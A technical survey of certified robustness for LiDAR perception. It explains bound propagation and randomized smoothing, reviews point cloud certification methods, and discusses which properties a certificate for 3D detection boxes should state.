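# Certified robustness for LiDAR object detection and point cloud segmentation

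## LiDAR scans, perception tasks and the kinds of certificate

In machine learning, a robustness certificate is a proof, for one model and one input, that the model's output stays correct under every change in a stated set. Researchers first developed these certificates for image classifiers and, around 2021, extended them to 3D point clouds, the kind of data a self-driving car's laser scanner produces. Most of the point cloud results concern networks that classify a single, isolated object. A self-driving car has the harder task of finding every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a scan of the whole street, and its software does this in several stages, each of which a proof would have to cover.

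### The scan

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser pulses. A common automotive design spins a vertical stack of lasers and records a return for each pulse that comes back, consisting of three coordinates and the strength of the reflection. One full turn of the sensor produces a scan, which is a list of these returns. The Velodyne HDL-64E, used to collect much of the research data, has 64 beams, turns ten times a second and reaches up to 120 m, according to *Multi-Space Alignments Towards Universal LiDAR Segmentation* (2024). In *SemanticKITTI*, Behley, Garbade and colleagues (2019) labelled 43,552 scans from this sensor, with 4,549 million points in all, or about 104,000 per scan. The nuScenes driving dataset was collected with a 32-beam sensor, and because fewer beams give fewer points, its scans hold nearly 40,000 points each, according to *Spherical Frustum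 Sparse Convolution Network for LiDAR Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2023).

These points are spaced very unevenly. The beams leave the sensor at fixed angles, so the gap between neighbouring returns grows in proportion to distance. Two beams 0.4° apart hit a wall 7 cm apart at 10 m and 35 cm apart at 50 m. Since the gap widens both vertically and horizontally, the number of returns on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. *MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the vertical effect from the beam angles of roadside sensors. An 80-beam unit puts 43 beams on a passenger car at 20 m, 21 at 40 m and 10 at 80 m. The annotators needed at least 40 points to place a box reliably, and the 16-beam unit returned that many from a car only out to about 20 m. A bicycle at 20 m has about as many points as a car at 40 m. A certificate for a distant cyclist therefore depends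 on very few points, and each one makes up a larger share of the evidence than a single point on a nearby car.

### Three tasks

Classification takes the points of one object, already cut out of its surroundings, and returns one label, such as "airplane". PointNet, the network that most point cloud certificates build on, handles about 1,000 points in this setting.

Segmentation assigns one label to every point. For single scans in the SemanticKITTI benchmark, each label is one of 19 classes, including road, building, car, person and pole. Part segmentation is a smaller version of the task that labels the parts of one isolated object, such as the wings and tail of an airplane.

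A detector returns a list of boxes. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) describes each box with seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its rotation about the vertical axis. Each box also has a class and a score for the detector's confidence that an object is there. A small change in the scan can shift or relabel a box and, because the list has no fixed length, can also delete the box or add another beside it. "The output stays correct" has an obvious meaning for a class label, but for a list of boxes somebody has to choose a definition.

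### From points to boxes

VoxelNet set a five-stage pattern that many later detectors followed, including SECOND (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) and PointPillars (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018).

1. The grid step sorts the points into voxels, which are small 3D cells (0.2 m by 0.2 m on the ground and 0.4 m high in VoxelNet), or into pillars, which are vertical columns of the grid.
2. The encoder, a small neural network, turns the points in each occupied cell into a fixed number of features.
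3. The convolutional backbone combines the features of neighbouring cells, layer after layer, so that each location draws on a growing part of the scene.
4. The box head computes, at each location on the ground plane, class scores and corrections to the position, size and rotation of preset boxes called anchors.
5. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes a predicted box when a higher-scoring box of the same class overlaps it strongly.

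PointPillars measures that overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and sets the limit at 0.5. Zhou and Tuzel report that more than 90% of voxels are empty. SECOND's backbone takes advantage of this by using sparse convolution, which skips every output cell that has no occupied cell within the kernel's reach.

### What a certificate proves

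Let f be a model, x an input and S(x) the perturbation set, meaning the changed inputs that the certificate covers. For a scan, S(x) might contain every scan made by moving each point of x by at most 1 cm. The certificate proves that f(x′) keeps the stated property for all x′ in S(x). It doesn't cover inputs outside S(x), so a proof for points that move by up to 1 cm gives no assurance about points that disappear. Certified accuracy, the usual summary figure, is the share of test items for which the model is right and provably stays right throughout S(x).

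The set has too many members to test them all, and failing to find one that causes an error does not prove that none exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show this in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They allowed each pixel of an "eight" to change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard attack, which follows the network's gradients towards a wrong answer, ran for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts and found no misclassified image. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limits that the network classified as a "two".

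A verifier is an algorithm that tries to prove such properties and returns true, false or unknown. Under the usual definitions, given in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the property holds. Verifiers that scale to larger networks tend to be sound and incomplete, so they sometimes fail to certify a property that holds. An unsound verifier is much worse because it can issue false certificates, and the annual competition for these tools penalizes wrong answers heavily. Under the rules in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

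Rounding can undermine a certificate even when the verification method is sound. Many verification algorithms treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but the vehicle's computer rounds every intermediate result, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. Ladner and colleagues check proposed counterexamples on one fixed version of the software, and they concede that this gives no verdict independent of the implementation for cases extremely close to the boundary. Rounding matters little for a certificate with a comfortable margin, but a certificate with a very small margin may not hold for the program that the vehicle runs.

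### Bound propagation

The most direct kind of certificate applies to the unmodified network. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) breaks the method into three steps: enclose all permitted inputs in a simple shape, push the shape through the network, and check that every output inside the resulting shape is correct. The shape may grow larger than necessary at each layer, but the certificate is sound only if the shape always contains every value the network could produce.

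Interval bound propagation uses the simplest shape, a lower and an upper limit for every number. If a coordinate reads 12.00 m and may move by 1 cm in either direction, its interval is 11.99 to 12.01 m. Gowal and colleagues give the rules for passing intervals through each layer, with the incoming intervals written as centres μ and half-widths r. A linear layer, which computes Wz + b, turns them into centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. An increasing function, such as the ReLU that sets negative numbers to zero, acts on the two ends of each interval separately. The proof is complete if the lowest possible score of the correct class at the last layer exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

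Its weakness is that intervals don't record how quantities depend on each other. Suppose two units copy a coordinate that may vary by 1 cm either way, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 2 cm either way. These overestimates build up from layer to layer until the final ranges overlap and the check fails, even though the network may be robust.

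Gowal and colleagues addressed this by training networks whose intervals stay narrow. On handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, only 2.23% of the test images were misclassified or lacked a proof. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels, the figure was 93.87%, even though each pixel could change by at most 1/255. Other tools keep more information during the calculation. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, bounds each unit by linear functions and, where those bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases.

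A successful proof of this kind gives a deterministic guarantee that holds whatever causes the perturbation. The cause may be an attacker who knows every weight of the network and picks the worst permitted change, or a sensor error that does the same damage.

### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing gives up the original network and certifies a replacement. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. To label an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, asks f for a label, and returns the label that f gives most often over all such noisy copies. Let p be the probability of that label. If p exceeds one half, their theorem guarantees that g returns the same label for every perturbation of x whose length is less than

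R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. (A slightly more general version also uses the probability of the runner-up label.) With σ = 0.25 m and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius R is 0.58 m.

The proof uses the classifier f that would make g most fragile, given that f returns the top label on a share p of the noisy copies. This worst-case f divides the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. A shift of length d then lowers the probability of the top label from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half exactly as long as d is less than R. Cohen and colleagues also show that p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius.

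"Length" here means the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared point displacements. A budget of 0.58 m lets an attacker move one point by 58 cm, or 100 points by 5.8 cm each. Spread over all 100,000 points of a scan, it comes to 1.8 mm per point, so a radius that may seem large for one isolated object is small for a street scene. Covering a 1 cm displacement of every point in such a scan would take a radius of 3.16 m. Certifying that radius at σ = 0.25 m would require the base classifier to err on fewer than one in 10³⁵ noisy copies.

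Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from random samples. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) sets out the standard procedure, which replaces p with a lower bound that holds with confidence 1 − α. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius at σ = 0.25 m is 0.62 m. If 100,000 copies all received the same label, the radius would rise only to 0.95 m. Segmentation needs one such test per point and a correction for running many tests at once. For numerical outputs such as box coordinates, the method uses a median instead of a vote.

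Smoothing assumes nothing about the internals of the base model f, which is a large advantage for a detector that begins with a grid and ends with NMS. It also scaled early to full-size ImageNet photographs, and Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of them against perturbations of length 0.5. This figure is not comparable with the ImageNet result of Gowal and colleagues, who limited the change to each pixel separately. The guarantee covers even the worst perturbation inside the radius, with a small probability α that the certificate is wrong because of sampling error. It applies only to the smoothed model and not to f, so the vehicle has to run the smoothed model, which takes many passes of the network for each scan.

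### Sampled guarantees

A third kind of statement resembles smoothing but is much weaker. An engineer keeps the original network, draws perturbations at random from some distribution, and counts failures. If 1,000 draws produce none, the same statistics as before show with 99.9% confidence that the network fails on fewer than 0.7% of perturbations from that distribution. They don't identify which perturbations cause those failures. Smoothing has a similar confidence level, but its uncertainty is in the estimate of p, and its conclusion covers every perturbation within the radius.

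In high dimensions, the harmful perturbations that random testing misses can be very small. Suppose a scan has 100,000 points, and so 300,000 coordinates, and the network's decision boundary is flat and lies 5 cm from the scan in Euclidean length. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm in each coordinate has a typical total length of about 5.5 m. But only the component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is 1 cm. The noise crosses the boundary about three times in ten million draws, so a test with 1,000 samples will almost certainly find no failures. An attacker who knows the perpendicular direction can cross the boundary with a perturbation barely longer than 5 cm, about a hundredth of the typical length of the noise.

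Cohen and colleagues recount that earlier researchers used robustness to Gaussian noise as a proxy for robustness to attack. The flat boundary shows how much the two can differ for an unchanged network. A sampled guarantee is still useful against ordinary measurement noise if the engineer's distribution resembles the sensor's errors on the road. It offers no protection against an adversary. It also doesn't cover systematic faults, such as a miscalibrated sensor that shifts a whole group of returns the same way, unless the distribution produced such faults often enough to affect the result.

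## Why most certificates cover a single labelled object

Methods for certifying point cloud classifiers cover different changes to the point cloud and prove their guarantees in different ways, but each starts from a single object already separated from its surroundings. This makes the proofs much easier, but most of the simplifications it allows don't apply to a street scene.

### Six methods

Most of the experiments use ModelNet40, which has 12,311 computer-drawn models in 40 categories such as tables and airplanes. Some add ScanObjectNN, which has 2,902 objects in 15 classes captured with 3D cameras. Standard preprocessing centres each object and scales it to fit a sphere of radius 1, so the lengths quoted for these methods are relative to the object's size.

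3DCertify, a verifier by Lorenz and colleagues, propagates bounds through PointNet for objects that rotate, shear, taper or twist. Two later methods, *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) and *3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022), use randomized smoothing for similar transformations. Where possible, both add noise to the parameter of the transformation. For example, they rotate the object by many random angles and take the majority label, so the certified radius is an angle. 3DCertify and TPC also extend to labelling the parts of an object.

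Two other methods certify against an attacker who can add, delete or move a limited number of points, with no limit on how far each point moves. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) classifies many random subsets of the points and takes a majority vote. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses a hash function to divide the points into disjoint groups. Because this division involves no randomness, PointCert's guarantee is deterministic.

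The most recent of the six is FreqCert, from Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*. It links neighbouring points into a graph, sorts them by how quickly the shape varies around them, and takes a vote among 32 overlapping slices of 128 points. Its radii are unproved because the proof has a serious gap. The proof is meant to show that a small perturbation leaves each point in the same slice, but the points inside a slice still move, and the proof doesn't limit how the classifier responds to that movement. One step also requires 2x + x² to be less than x/2, which is false for every positive x.

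| Method | Points per object | Changes covered | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DCertify, Lorenz and colleagues | 16 to 2,048 | rotation, shear, taper, twist; a small shift of every coordinate | 95.7% of correctly classified objects, rotation of up to 60° about the vertical axis |
| PointGuard, Liu and colleagues | 2,048 | added, deleted or moved points | 69.7% certified accuracy, 30 moved points |
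| PointCert, Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 | added, deleted or moved points | 79% certified accuracy, 50 changed points |
| TPC, Chu and colleagues | 16 to 1,024 | rotation, shear, taper, twist; L2 length | 81.3% certified accuracy, any rotation about the vertical axis |
| 3DeformRS, Pérez and colleagues | 16 to 1,024 | the same, and translation | 100% of correctly classified objects, rotation of up to 3° about the vertical axis |
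| FreqCert, Zhou and colleagues | 1,024 or 2,048 | L2 length | reported radii up to 0.12, unproved |

### Votes need a short list of answers

PointCert has the simplest proof of the six. It sorts 10,000 points into 400 groups of about 25 and classifies each group separately. An added or deleted point affects one group, and a moved point affects at most two, the one it leaves and the one it joins. Each affected group can switch its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by at most two votes per affected group. If 300 groups vote for "airplane" and 60 for the runner-up, the lead of 240 is enough to withstand 120 added points or 60 moved ones. Certifying 50 moved points requires a lead of about 200 votes out of 400, and 79% of the test objects had that lead for the correct label.

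Leads this large are possible because the 400 groups' votes are split among only 40 labels. A detector returns a list of boxes with real-valued coordinates, and two runs on slightly different points will hardly ever match exactly, so the 400 groups could easily produce 400 different lists with one vote each. Rounding the coordinates doesn't help much, since a scene with 12 objects and three plausible rounded positions for each still allows 531,441 lists.

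One could instead vote on each box separately, but this needs a rule for matching boxes across lists. Two pedestrians side by side may get two boxes in some lists and one in others. The perturbation can change the matching as well as the boxes, so the proof has to cover the matching rule too. Taking medians of box coordinates, as smoothing does for numerical outputs, requires the same matching.

Rotation is also harder to certify for detection than for classification. A rotated chair is still a chair, so a classification certificate can require a constant label. In detection, the correct box rotates with the object, so the output has to change too. Certifying the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the detector reports a pedestrian in a fixed patch of road, would again allow a vote between two possible answers, but the guarantee would be narrower.

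### Subsets that miss the pedestrian

PointGuard relies on an airplane remaining recognizable from a few of its points. Liu and colleagues used subsets of only 16 points out of 2,048 and trained the classifier on such subsets. Let n be the number of points, k the size of a subset, r the number of points an attacker moves, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k points from n. The share of subsets that contain no moved point is C(n − r, k)/C(n, k). Their theorem guarantees the label if

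1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k) < (p₁ − p₂)/2,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most frequent labels. With 30 moved points, 79% of the subsets contain none of them, and the proof goes through if the top label leads by more than 0.42. The lead can never exceed 1, so more than half of the subsets must be free of moved points. With these settings that limits r to 86, however good the classifier is.

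If a pedestrian has 30 returns in a scan of 100,000 points, a random subset of 1,000 points contains 0.3 of those returns on average. About 74% of subsets contain none, and 22% contain exactly one. No network can find a pedestrian from one return or none, so the majority vote would be an empty road, and the theorem would certify that wrong answer as stable.

Larger subsets don't solve the problem. To keep five of the 30 returns on average, a subset needs about 16,700 points, a sixth of the scan. Each moved point then falls into a sixth of the subsets, so even a unanimous vote tolerates only three moved points anywhere in the scan. If each subset contains half of the scan, the vote tolerates none. Cropping the scan to the pedestrian's surroundings first would remove the background, so changes there would no longer count. But keeping five of the 30 returns would still mean keeping a sixth of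 the remaining points, and the limit would again be three.

PointCert's partition does no better. If it splits the scan into 400 groups, at least 370 contain no return from the pedestrian. With six groups, each would hold about five of the pedestrian's returns, and a unanimous vote would tolerate one moved point.

### One radius shared by every coordinate

The L2 radius from Gaussian smoothing limits the combined size of the perturbation across all points. The 0.58 m radius in the earlier example allows a single return to move by 58 cm if the others stay fixed. Whether it also covers 1 cm of jitter on every coordinate depends on the number of points. On an object with 1,024 points, this jitter has an L2 norm of √3,072 × 1 cm, or 55 cm, which is just within the radius. On a scan with 100,000 points, the norm is 5.5 m, almost ten times the radius.

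This affects comparisons between objects with different numbers of points. Chu and colleagues report that certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.1 rises from 61.9% with 16 points to 77.3% with 256. But if the perturbation is spread evenly, that radius lets each point move by 0.025 when there are 16 points and by only about 0.006 when there are 256. Part of the improvement may come from the smaller movement allowed per point.

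An L2 guarantee is weaker still when its radius is converted into a number of freely moved points. Liu and colleagues note that two points of a ModelNet40 object can lie up to 2√3 (about 3.46) apart, so covering one freely moved point takes a radius that large, and covering 30 takes a radius of 19. They report that smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified no objects at 30 moved points, while PointGuard certified 69.7%. With the 10,000 samples and 99.99% confidence they used for PointGuard, smoothing at that noise level could not have certified any, because it can't prove a radius above about 1.56 even if every sample receives the same label. In a scan that reaches 120 m in every direction, two returns can be 240 m apart, so covering one freely moved point would take a radius of 240 m.

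Better L2 certificates narrow the gap but do not close it. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) measures the perturbation after matching the old points to the new ones as closely as possible, so reordering the list adds nothing to the distance. For a network whose output ignores the order of the points, existing L2 certificates carry over to this distance. The largest radius it quotes is an average of 0.959, from a verifier built specifically for PointNet. If that radius were in metres, it would be about a sixth of the jitter in the full scan.

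Smoothing the parameter of a transformation avoids the shared budget, because a rotation angle is one number no matter how many points rotate. Pérez and colleagues found an average certified radius of 2.64 radians for PointNet under rotation about the vertical axis, helped by random rotations in training. The average was 0.09 for noise on every coordinate. This advantage could carry over to a scene when the whole scan changes together, for instance if the sensor is mounted at a slightly wrong angle, but independent errors in 100,000 returns can't be reduced to a few parameters.

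### Centring and scaling

Objects are normally centred and rescaled to a standard size before classification, so their original position and size don't affect the result. Lorenz and colleagues and Chu and colleagues therefore leave translation and scaling out of their tests. Both matter on the road, where a detector must find which points belong to an object before the object can be centred.

Pérez and colleagues did test translation, without re-centring the objects afterwards. PointNet's average certified radius on ModelNet40 was 0.07, equivalent to about 16 cm for a 4.5 m car scaled to the unit sphere. CurveNet, a more recent network, reached 1.32 on ModelNet40 after training with random shifts and changes of scale, but only 0.19 on the real scans of ScanObjectNN, where its training included neither. Detectors with convolutional backbones have some built-in tolerance to translation because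 they apply the same weights at every location, but only for shifts that line up with the grid.

An attacker can also influence the preparation. If someone adds a single false return 10 m from the car, the scaling step shrinks the car to less than a quarter of its usual size. A certificate for changes made after the preparation does not cover this case.

Scaling also keeps some of the proofs computationally feasible. To certify rotations about arbitrary axes, Chu and colleagues test a grid of rotations and use an L2 radius to cover the gaps between them. The required radius is proportional to the norm of the point cloud (the square root of the sum of the squared distances from the origin). This norm is at most 8 for 64 points inside the unit sphere, but about 6,300 m for 100,000 returns at a typical distance of 20 m. With the same L2 radius in metres, the grid would have to be about 800 times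 finer in each of three dimensions, requiring about 500 million times as many rotations.

### Bounds that loosen as points are added

Bound propagation requires neither a vote nor a shared L2 budget, but its bounds can become too loose to prove anything. 3DCertify shows where this happens.

Its first step encloses all the rotated copies of an object. A rotation by an angle θ about the vertical axis moves a point's x coordinate to x cos θ − y sin θ, and the verifier needs straight lines above and below this curve. Lorenz and colleagues use a first-order Taylor approximation. For a range of angles centred on zero, the tangent is x − yθ, and the error is

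½(−x cos ξ + y sin ξ)θ²

for some angle ξ in the range. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit for this error, and adding each of them to the tangent produces two parallel lines that enclose the curve. For a point with x = y = 1 and rotations of up to 3°, the lines are 0.0014 apart, while a plain interval for the coordinate would be 0.105 wide. The lines also keep θ as a common variable, which preserves the fact that all the points turn together. For rotations of up to 60°, which the verifier splits into pieces of 2°, these bounds certified 95.7% of the correctly classified objects, against 54.3% for intervals.

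This step already works at the size of a LiDAR scan, as enclosing the rotations of 300,000 points took a tenth of a second on a single processor thread. Scaling becomes difficult in the next step, inside the network.

PointNet computes 1,024 features for every point and then applies max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each feature over all the points. Suppose that one input a lies between −1 and 0.25, another input b lies between 0 and 1, and y is the larger of the two. An earlier verifier, DeepPoly, uses b as the lower bound for y and the constant 1 as the upper bound. Because the upper bound doesn't depend on the inputs, the calculation still allows y to be as high as 1 when b is 0. 3DCertify computes the smallest convex shape that contains every possible combination of a, b and y, and obtains the upper bound y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75b, which limits y to 0.25 when b is 0. The computation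 needed to find this shape grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method takes the maximum over small groups of up to 10 values, then over the results, and so on.

The improvement slows the loss of precision but doesn't stop it. Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate PointNet for each number of points per object and tried to certify rotations of up to 3° about the vertical axis without splitting the range. They succeeded for 97.5% of the correctly classified objects with 16 points, 93.5% with 64, 66.7% with 256 and 37.1% with 1,024. With DeepPoly's own bound, the figure for 1,024 points was 28.1%.

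Larger networks of this kind are probably not that fragile. Pérez and colleagues smoothed a model with the same trained weights over the rotation angle and certified 100% of the correctly classified objects at 1,024 points. Their guarantee covers only the smoothed model, but the result suggests that loose bounds cause much of the decline. Smoothing also has an advantage at larger sizes outside point clouds. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still concludes that it scales to larger datasets and models than deterministic verification does.

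Training can tighten the bounds considerably. Lorenz and colleagues also considered independent shifts of up to 0.01 in every coordinate, about 1% of the object's size. An ordinarily trained PointNet with 64 points classified 85.7% of the objects correctly, but the verifier certified none of them. After training with interval bound propagation on objects with 2,048 points, accuracy was 77.4% and the verifier certified 94.9% of the correctly classified objects, or roughly 73% of all objects tested. The number of points therefore doesn't by itself rule out a proof. This perturbation set is also useful for sensor noise, because the limit applies to each point separately, however many points there are.

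Accuracy was about eight percentage points lower than with the ordinary 64-point network. The objects still had only a fiftieth as many points as a full scan, and the network was a simplified PointNet without T-Nets, the small subnetworks that align the input and improve accuracy. Verifiers based on linear bounds could not handle T-Nets efficiently.

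## What a guarantee for 3D boxes should state

A certificate for a detector needs a definition of correct boxes, and several are possible. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study on verifying a wildfire detector, explains that networks that learn from data come without a formal specification, so engineers have to design the properties separately. The choice of property matters because a detector can provably satisfy one and fail another in the same scene.

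### Five properties

Let x be a scan, S(x) the perturbation set and G the true box of one object. Let R(x′) be the boxes in the detector's final output for x′ that have the object's class and a score of at least τ, the threshold for reporting a detection. Let F be a region that contains no object, and r(B) the distance from the vehicle to the nearest point of box B. Each statement below must hold for every x′ in S(x).

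| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | R(x′) ≠ ∅ | the detector reports some box of the right class |
| Overlap | IoU(B, G) ≥ t for some B in R(x′) | a reported box matches the true box closely enough |
| No false box | B ∩ F = ∅ for every reported box B of any class | no box appears in empty space |
| Containment | G ⊆ B for some B in R(x′) | a reported box encloses the whole object |
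| Distance | r(G) − d ≤ r(B) ≤ r(G) + d for some B in R(x′) | the distance to the nearest face is wrong by at most d |

Presence is the weakest guarantee, and it is useful only if it specifies where the box should be. Otherwise, a detector that loses the pedestrian ahead still passes if it reports another one across the street. The YOLO benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a presence property for a small camera-image detector. It requires at least one box to keep predicting the same object above a score threshold under any bounded change to the image. The property applies to the network's 845 candidate boxes before NMS, so it doesn't cover the final list of detections.

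A detector can also be certified for presence but not overlap, or for overlap but not presence. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certified smoothed detectors on 62 simulated scenes in which the car ahead rotates, testing separately whether the score stays at or above 0.8 and whether the IoU stays above 0.5. For rotations of up to 10°, SECOND had a certified IoU in every scene and a certified score in none. FocalsConv, which combines LiDAR with a camera, had the opposite result. SECOND's box was in the right place, but its score was too low to count as a detection. FocalsConv's detection came with no proof of where the car was. A vehicle needs both guarantees from the same box, so the overlap property above considers only boxes that pass the score threshold.

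A detector that covered the road with boxes of every size could satisfy every property except "no false box". *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) nevertheless leaves false boxes out of the safety requirement and treats them as a performance issue. A footnote makes an exception for driver-assistance functions such as automatic emergency braking, where a false box can lead to a rear-end collision. The exception seems too narrow, since a driverless car that brakes hard for a false box can also be hit from behind.

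Guarantees of presence and of "no false box" also limit each other. Suppose a pedestrian accounts for 30 returns, and without the pedestrian the same 30 pulses would hit the wall behind. The two scans differ in 30 returns, so moving 15 in each can make them identical. A presence certificate for the scan with the pedestrian would require a box in the resulting scan, and a no-false-box certificate for the scan without the pedestrian would forbid it, so no detector can have both certificates if an attacker may move 15 points.

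*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) defines a pedestrian detection as safe if the predicted box contains the pedestrian. Cheng calculates how much to enlarge a box to guarantee containment, given fixed tolerances for the box's centre, size and heading. If the centre may be off by δx and δy, a margin of √(δx² + δy²) on every side covers the shift. If the heading may also be off by an angle α, a car of length L and width W takes up a width of L sin α + W cos α, and half of the increase over W goes onto each side. The ends need a similar addition.

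For a car of 4.5 by 1.8 m, with tolerances of 10 cm in each direction and 10° in heading and an exact predicted size, the formula adds 26 cm at each end and 52 cm on each side. The enlarged box measures 5.0 by 2.8 m and is guaranteed to contain the car, but its IoU with the car is only 0.57 even when the two are centred and aligned. Containment alone also sets no upper limit on size, so a box that fills the street would satisfy the guarantee.

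The distance property is the closest to what a braking decision needs, but it ignores sideways position, so a box at the right distance in the wrong lane could pass. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (Deng, Qi and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures two distances to the nearest part of the object, one along the vehicle's heading and one sideways from its line of travel. The error is the true distance minus the predicted one. A positive error means that the box sticks out too far towards the vehicle or its path, and a negative error means that it leaves part of the object uncovered. A certificate should probably set separate limits for the two signs, because a car that seems too far away delays braking and one that seems too near causes unnecessary braking.

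The labelled box only approximates the object. Deng and colleagues compared boxes with the object's surface, which they reconstructed from many LiDAR scans. Even for labelled boxes, the larger of the two distance errors averaged 6 cm within 5 m of the vehicle and 13 cm between 20 and 40 m. A certificate with d = 10 cm at 30 m would therefore guarantee that the predicted box is closer to the labelled box than the labelled box typically is to the real car.

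### Overlap as a measure of safety

Benchmarks usually judge a predicted box by its overlap with the true box or by the distance between their centres. *Contour Errors* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the KITTI and Waymo driving datasets require an IoU of at least 0.7 for vehicles, while nuScenes accepts any box whose centre is within 2 m of the true one.

Take the same car, directly ahead and facing away, and compare boxes as seen from above. If the predicted box has the right size but is shifted by s along a side of length L, then

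IoU = (L − s)/(L + s),

which falls to a threshold t at s = L(1 − t)/(1 + t). For t = 0.7, the box may be off by 0.79 m lengthwise but only 0.32 m sideways. The lengthwise tolerance is 2.5 times larger simply because the car is 2.5 times longer than it is wide, even though the lengthwise error is the one that matters for braking. A pedestrian's box with sides of 0.6 m fails a threshold of 0.5 as soon as it shifts by more than 0.2 m in either direction.

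Errors in size allow a larger mistake in distance than shifts do:

| Single error in the car's box | Amount at which IoU reaches 0.7 | Error in the distance to the car |
|---|---|---|
| shifted lengthwise | 0.79 m | 0.79 m, too far or too near |
| shifted sideways | 0.32 m | none |
| near end cut short | 1.35 m | 1.35 m too far |
| near end too long | 1.93 m | 1.93 m too near |
| wrong heading | about 16° | 0.16 m too near |

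The 1.35 m is the largest possible error when the predicted box is too far away. If the nearest part of the box lies e metres beyond the car's rear, the box misses the first e metres of the car, and its IoU can be at most (L − e)/L. An IoU certificate at threshold t therefore also guarantees that this distance error is at most (1 − t)L. For this car, that is 2.25 m at a threshold of 0.5 and 23 cm at 0.95. For a 12 m bus, a threshold of 0.7 allows 3.6 m.

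*Logically Sound Arguments* concludes that, under certain assumptions about the motion planner, IoU has no direct correlation with safety. The bound suggests a milder conclusion, that IoU limits the dangerous error but too loosely at common thresholds to be of much use. *Unaligned but Safe* (2022) describes a repair for camera detectors, which involves measuring how much the boxes that pass an IoU threshold must grow to enclose the true boxes in the training data, and then enlarging every box by that factor. Because the factor comes from observed cases, a new scene may need a larger one.

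IoU also treats errors in opposite directions alike. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two predictions for a truck that have the same IoU and the same centre error, although one puts the truck too far away and the other too near. The paper proposes instead that the predicted box should cover the true box as seen from the vehicle, and should start no farther away than the true box. The second constraint is necessary because a large box behind the truck can still cover it from the vehicle's viewpoint.

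Driving data support the concern. Deng and colleagues tested PV-RCNN, a strong LiDAR detector, and counted a collision when an object overlapped an enlarged outline of the vehicle. Mean IoU was almost the same whether the predicted box and the true shape both indicated a collision (0.903) or only one did (0.904), but mean distance error was 11 cm in the first case and 16 cm in the second. In a driving simulation, Liao and colleagues found that mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, had a correlation of 0.699 with the collision rate (ignoring the sign). The correlation was 0.814 for a score based on their constraints, 0.806 for the nuScenes benchmark score, and 0.925 for the average of those two scores. The constraints therefore seem to work best as an addition to ordinary accuracy.

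IoU can also be too strict. Kaul and colleagues matched boxes by the corners nearest the vehicle and found that 47% of the car matches and 75% of the pedestrian matches fell below an IoU of 0.7. But their limit for a car match was 2.5 m, so some of those boxes should have failed. The pedestrian result is more convincing because the limit was only 0.5 m.

### Many objects in one scan

For a scene with true boxes G₁ to Gₘ, a certificate can require that, for every x′ in S(x), each object can be assigned a different reported box with the chosen property. Requiring different boxes matters for containment, because one wide box could enclose two pedestrians and hide that there are two. If the property is an IoU above 0.5 and the true boxes don't overlap, this requirement is redundant, because more than half of the predicted box must lie inside the object, and this can't be true for two objects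 at once. The certificate still allows extra boxes, so fixing the number of objects requires a further condition on the length of the list.

The assignment may differ from one x′ to the next. Two neighbouring candidates for the same car might swap ranks after a small perturbation, but the detector would still output a good box. A verifier that follows one fixed candidate therefore has to prove more than necessary. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) certifies the highest-scoring box around a runway and assumes that the same candidate always ranks first. The assumption is harmless for the networks in that paper, which output a single box, but a detector with hundreds of candidates would also need a proof of the ranking.

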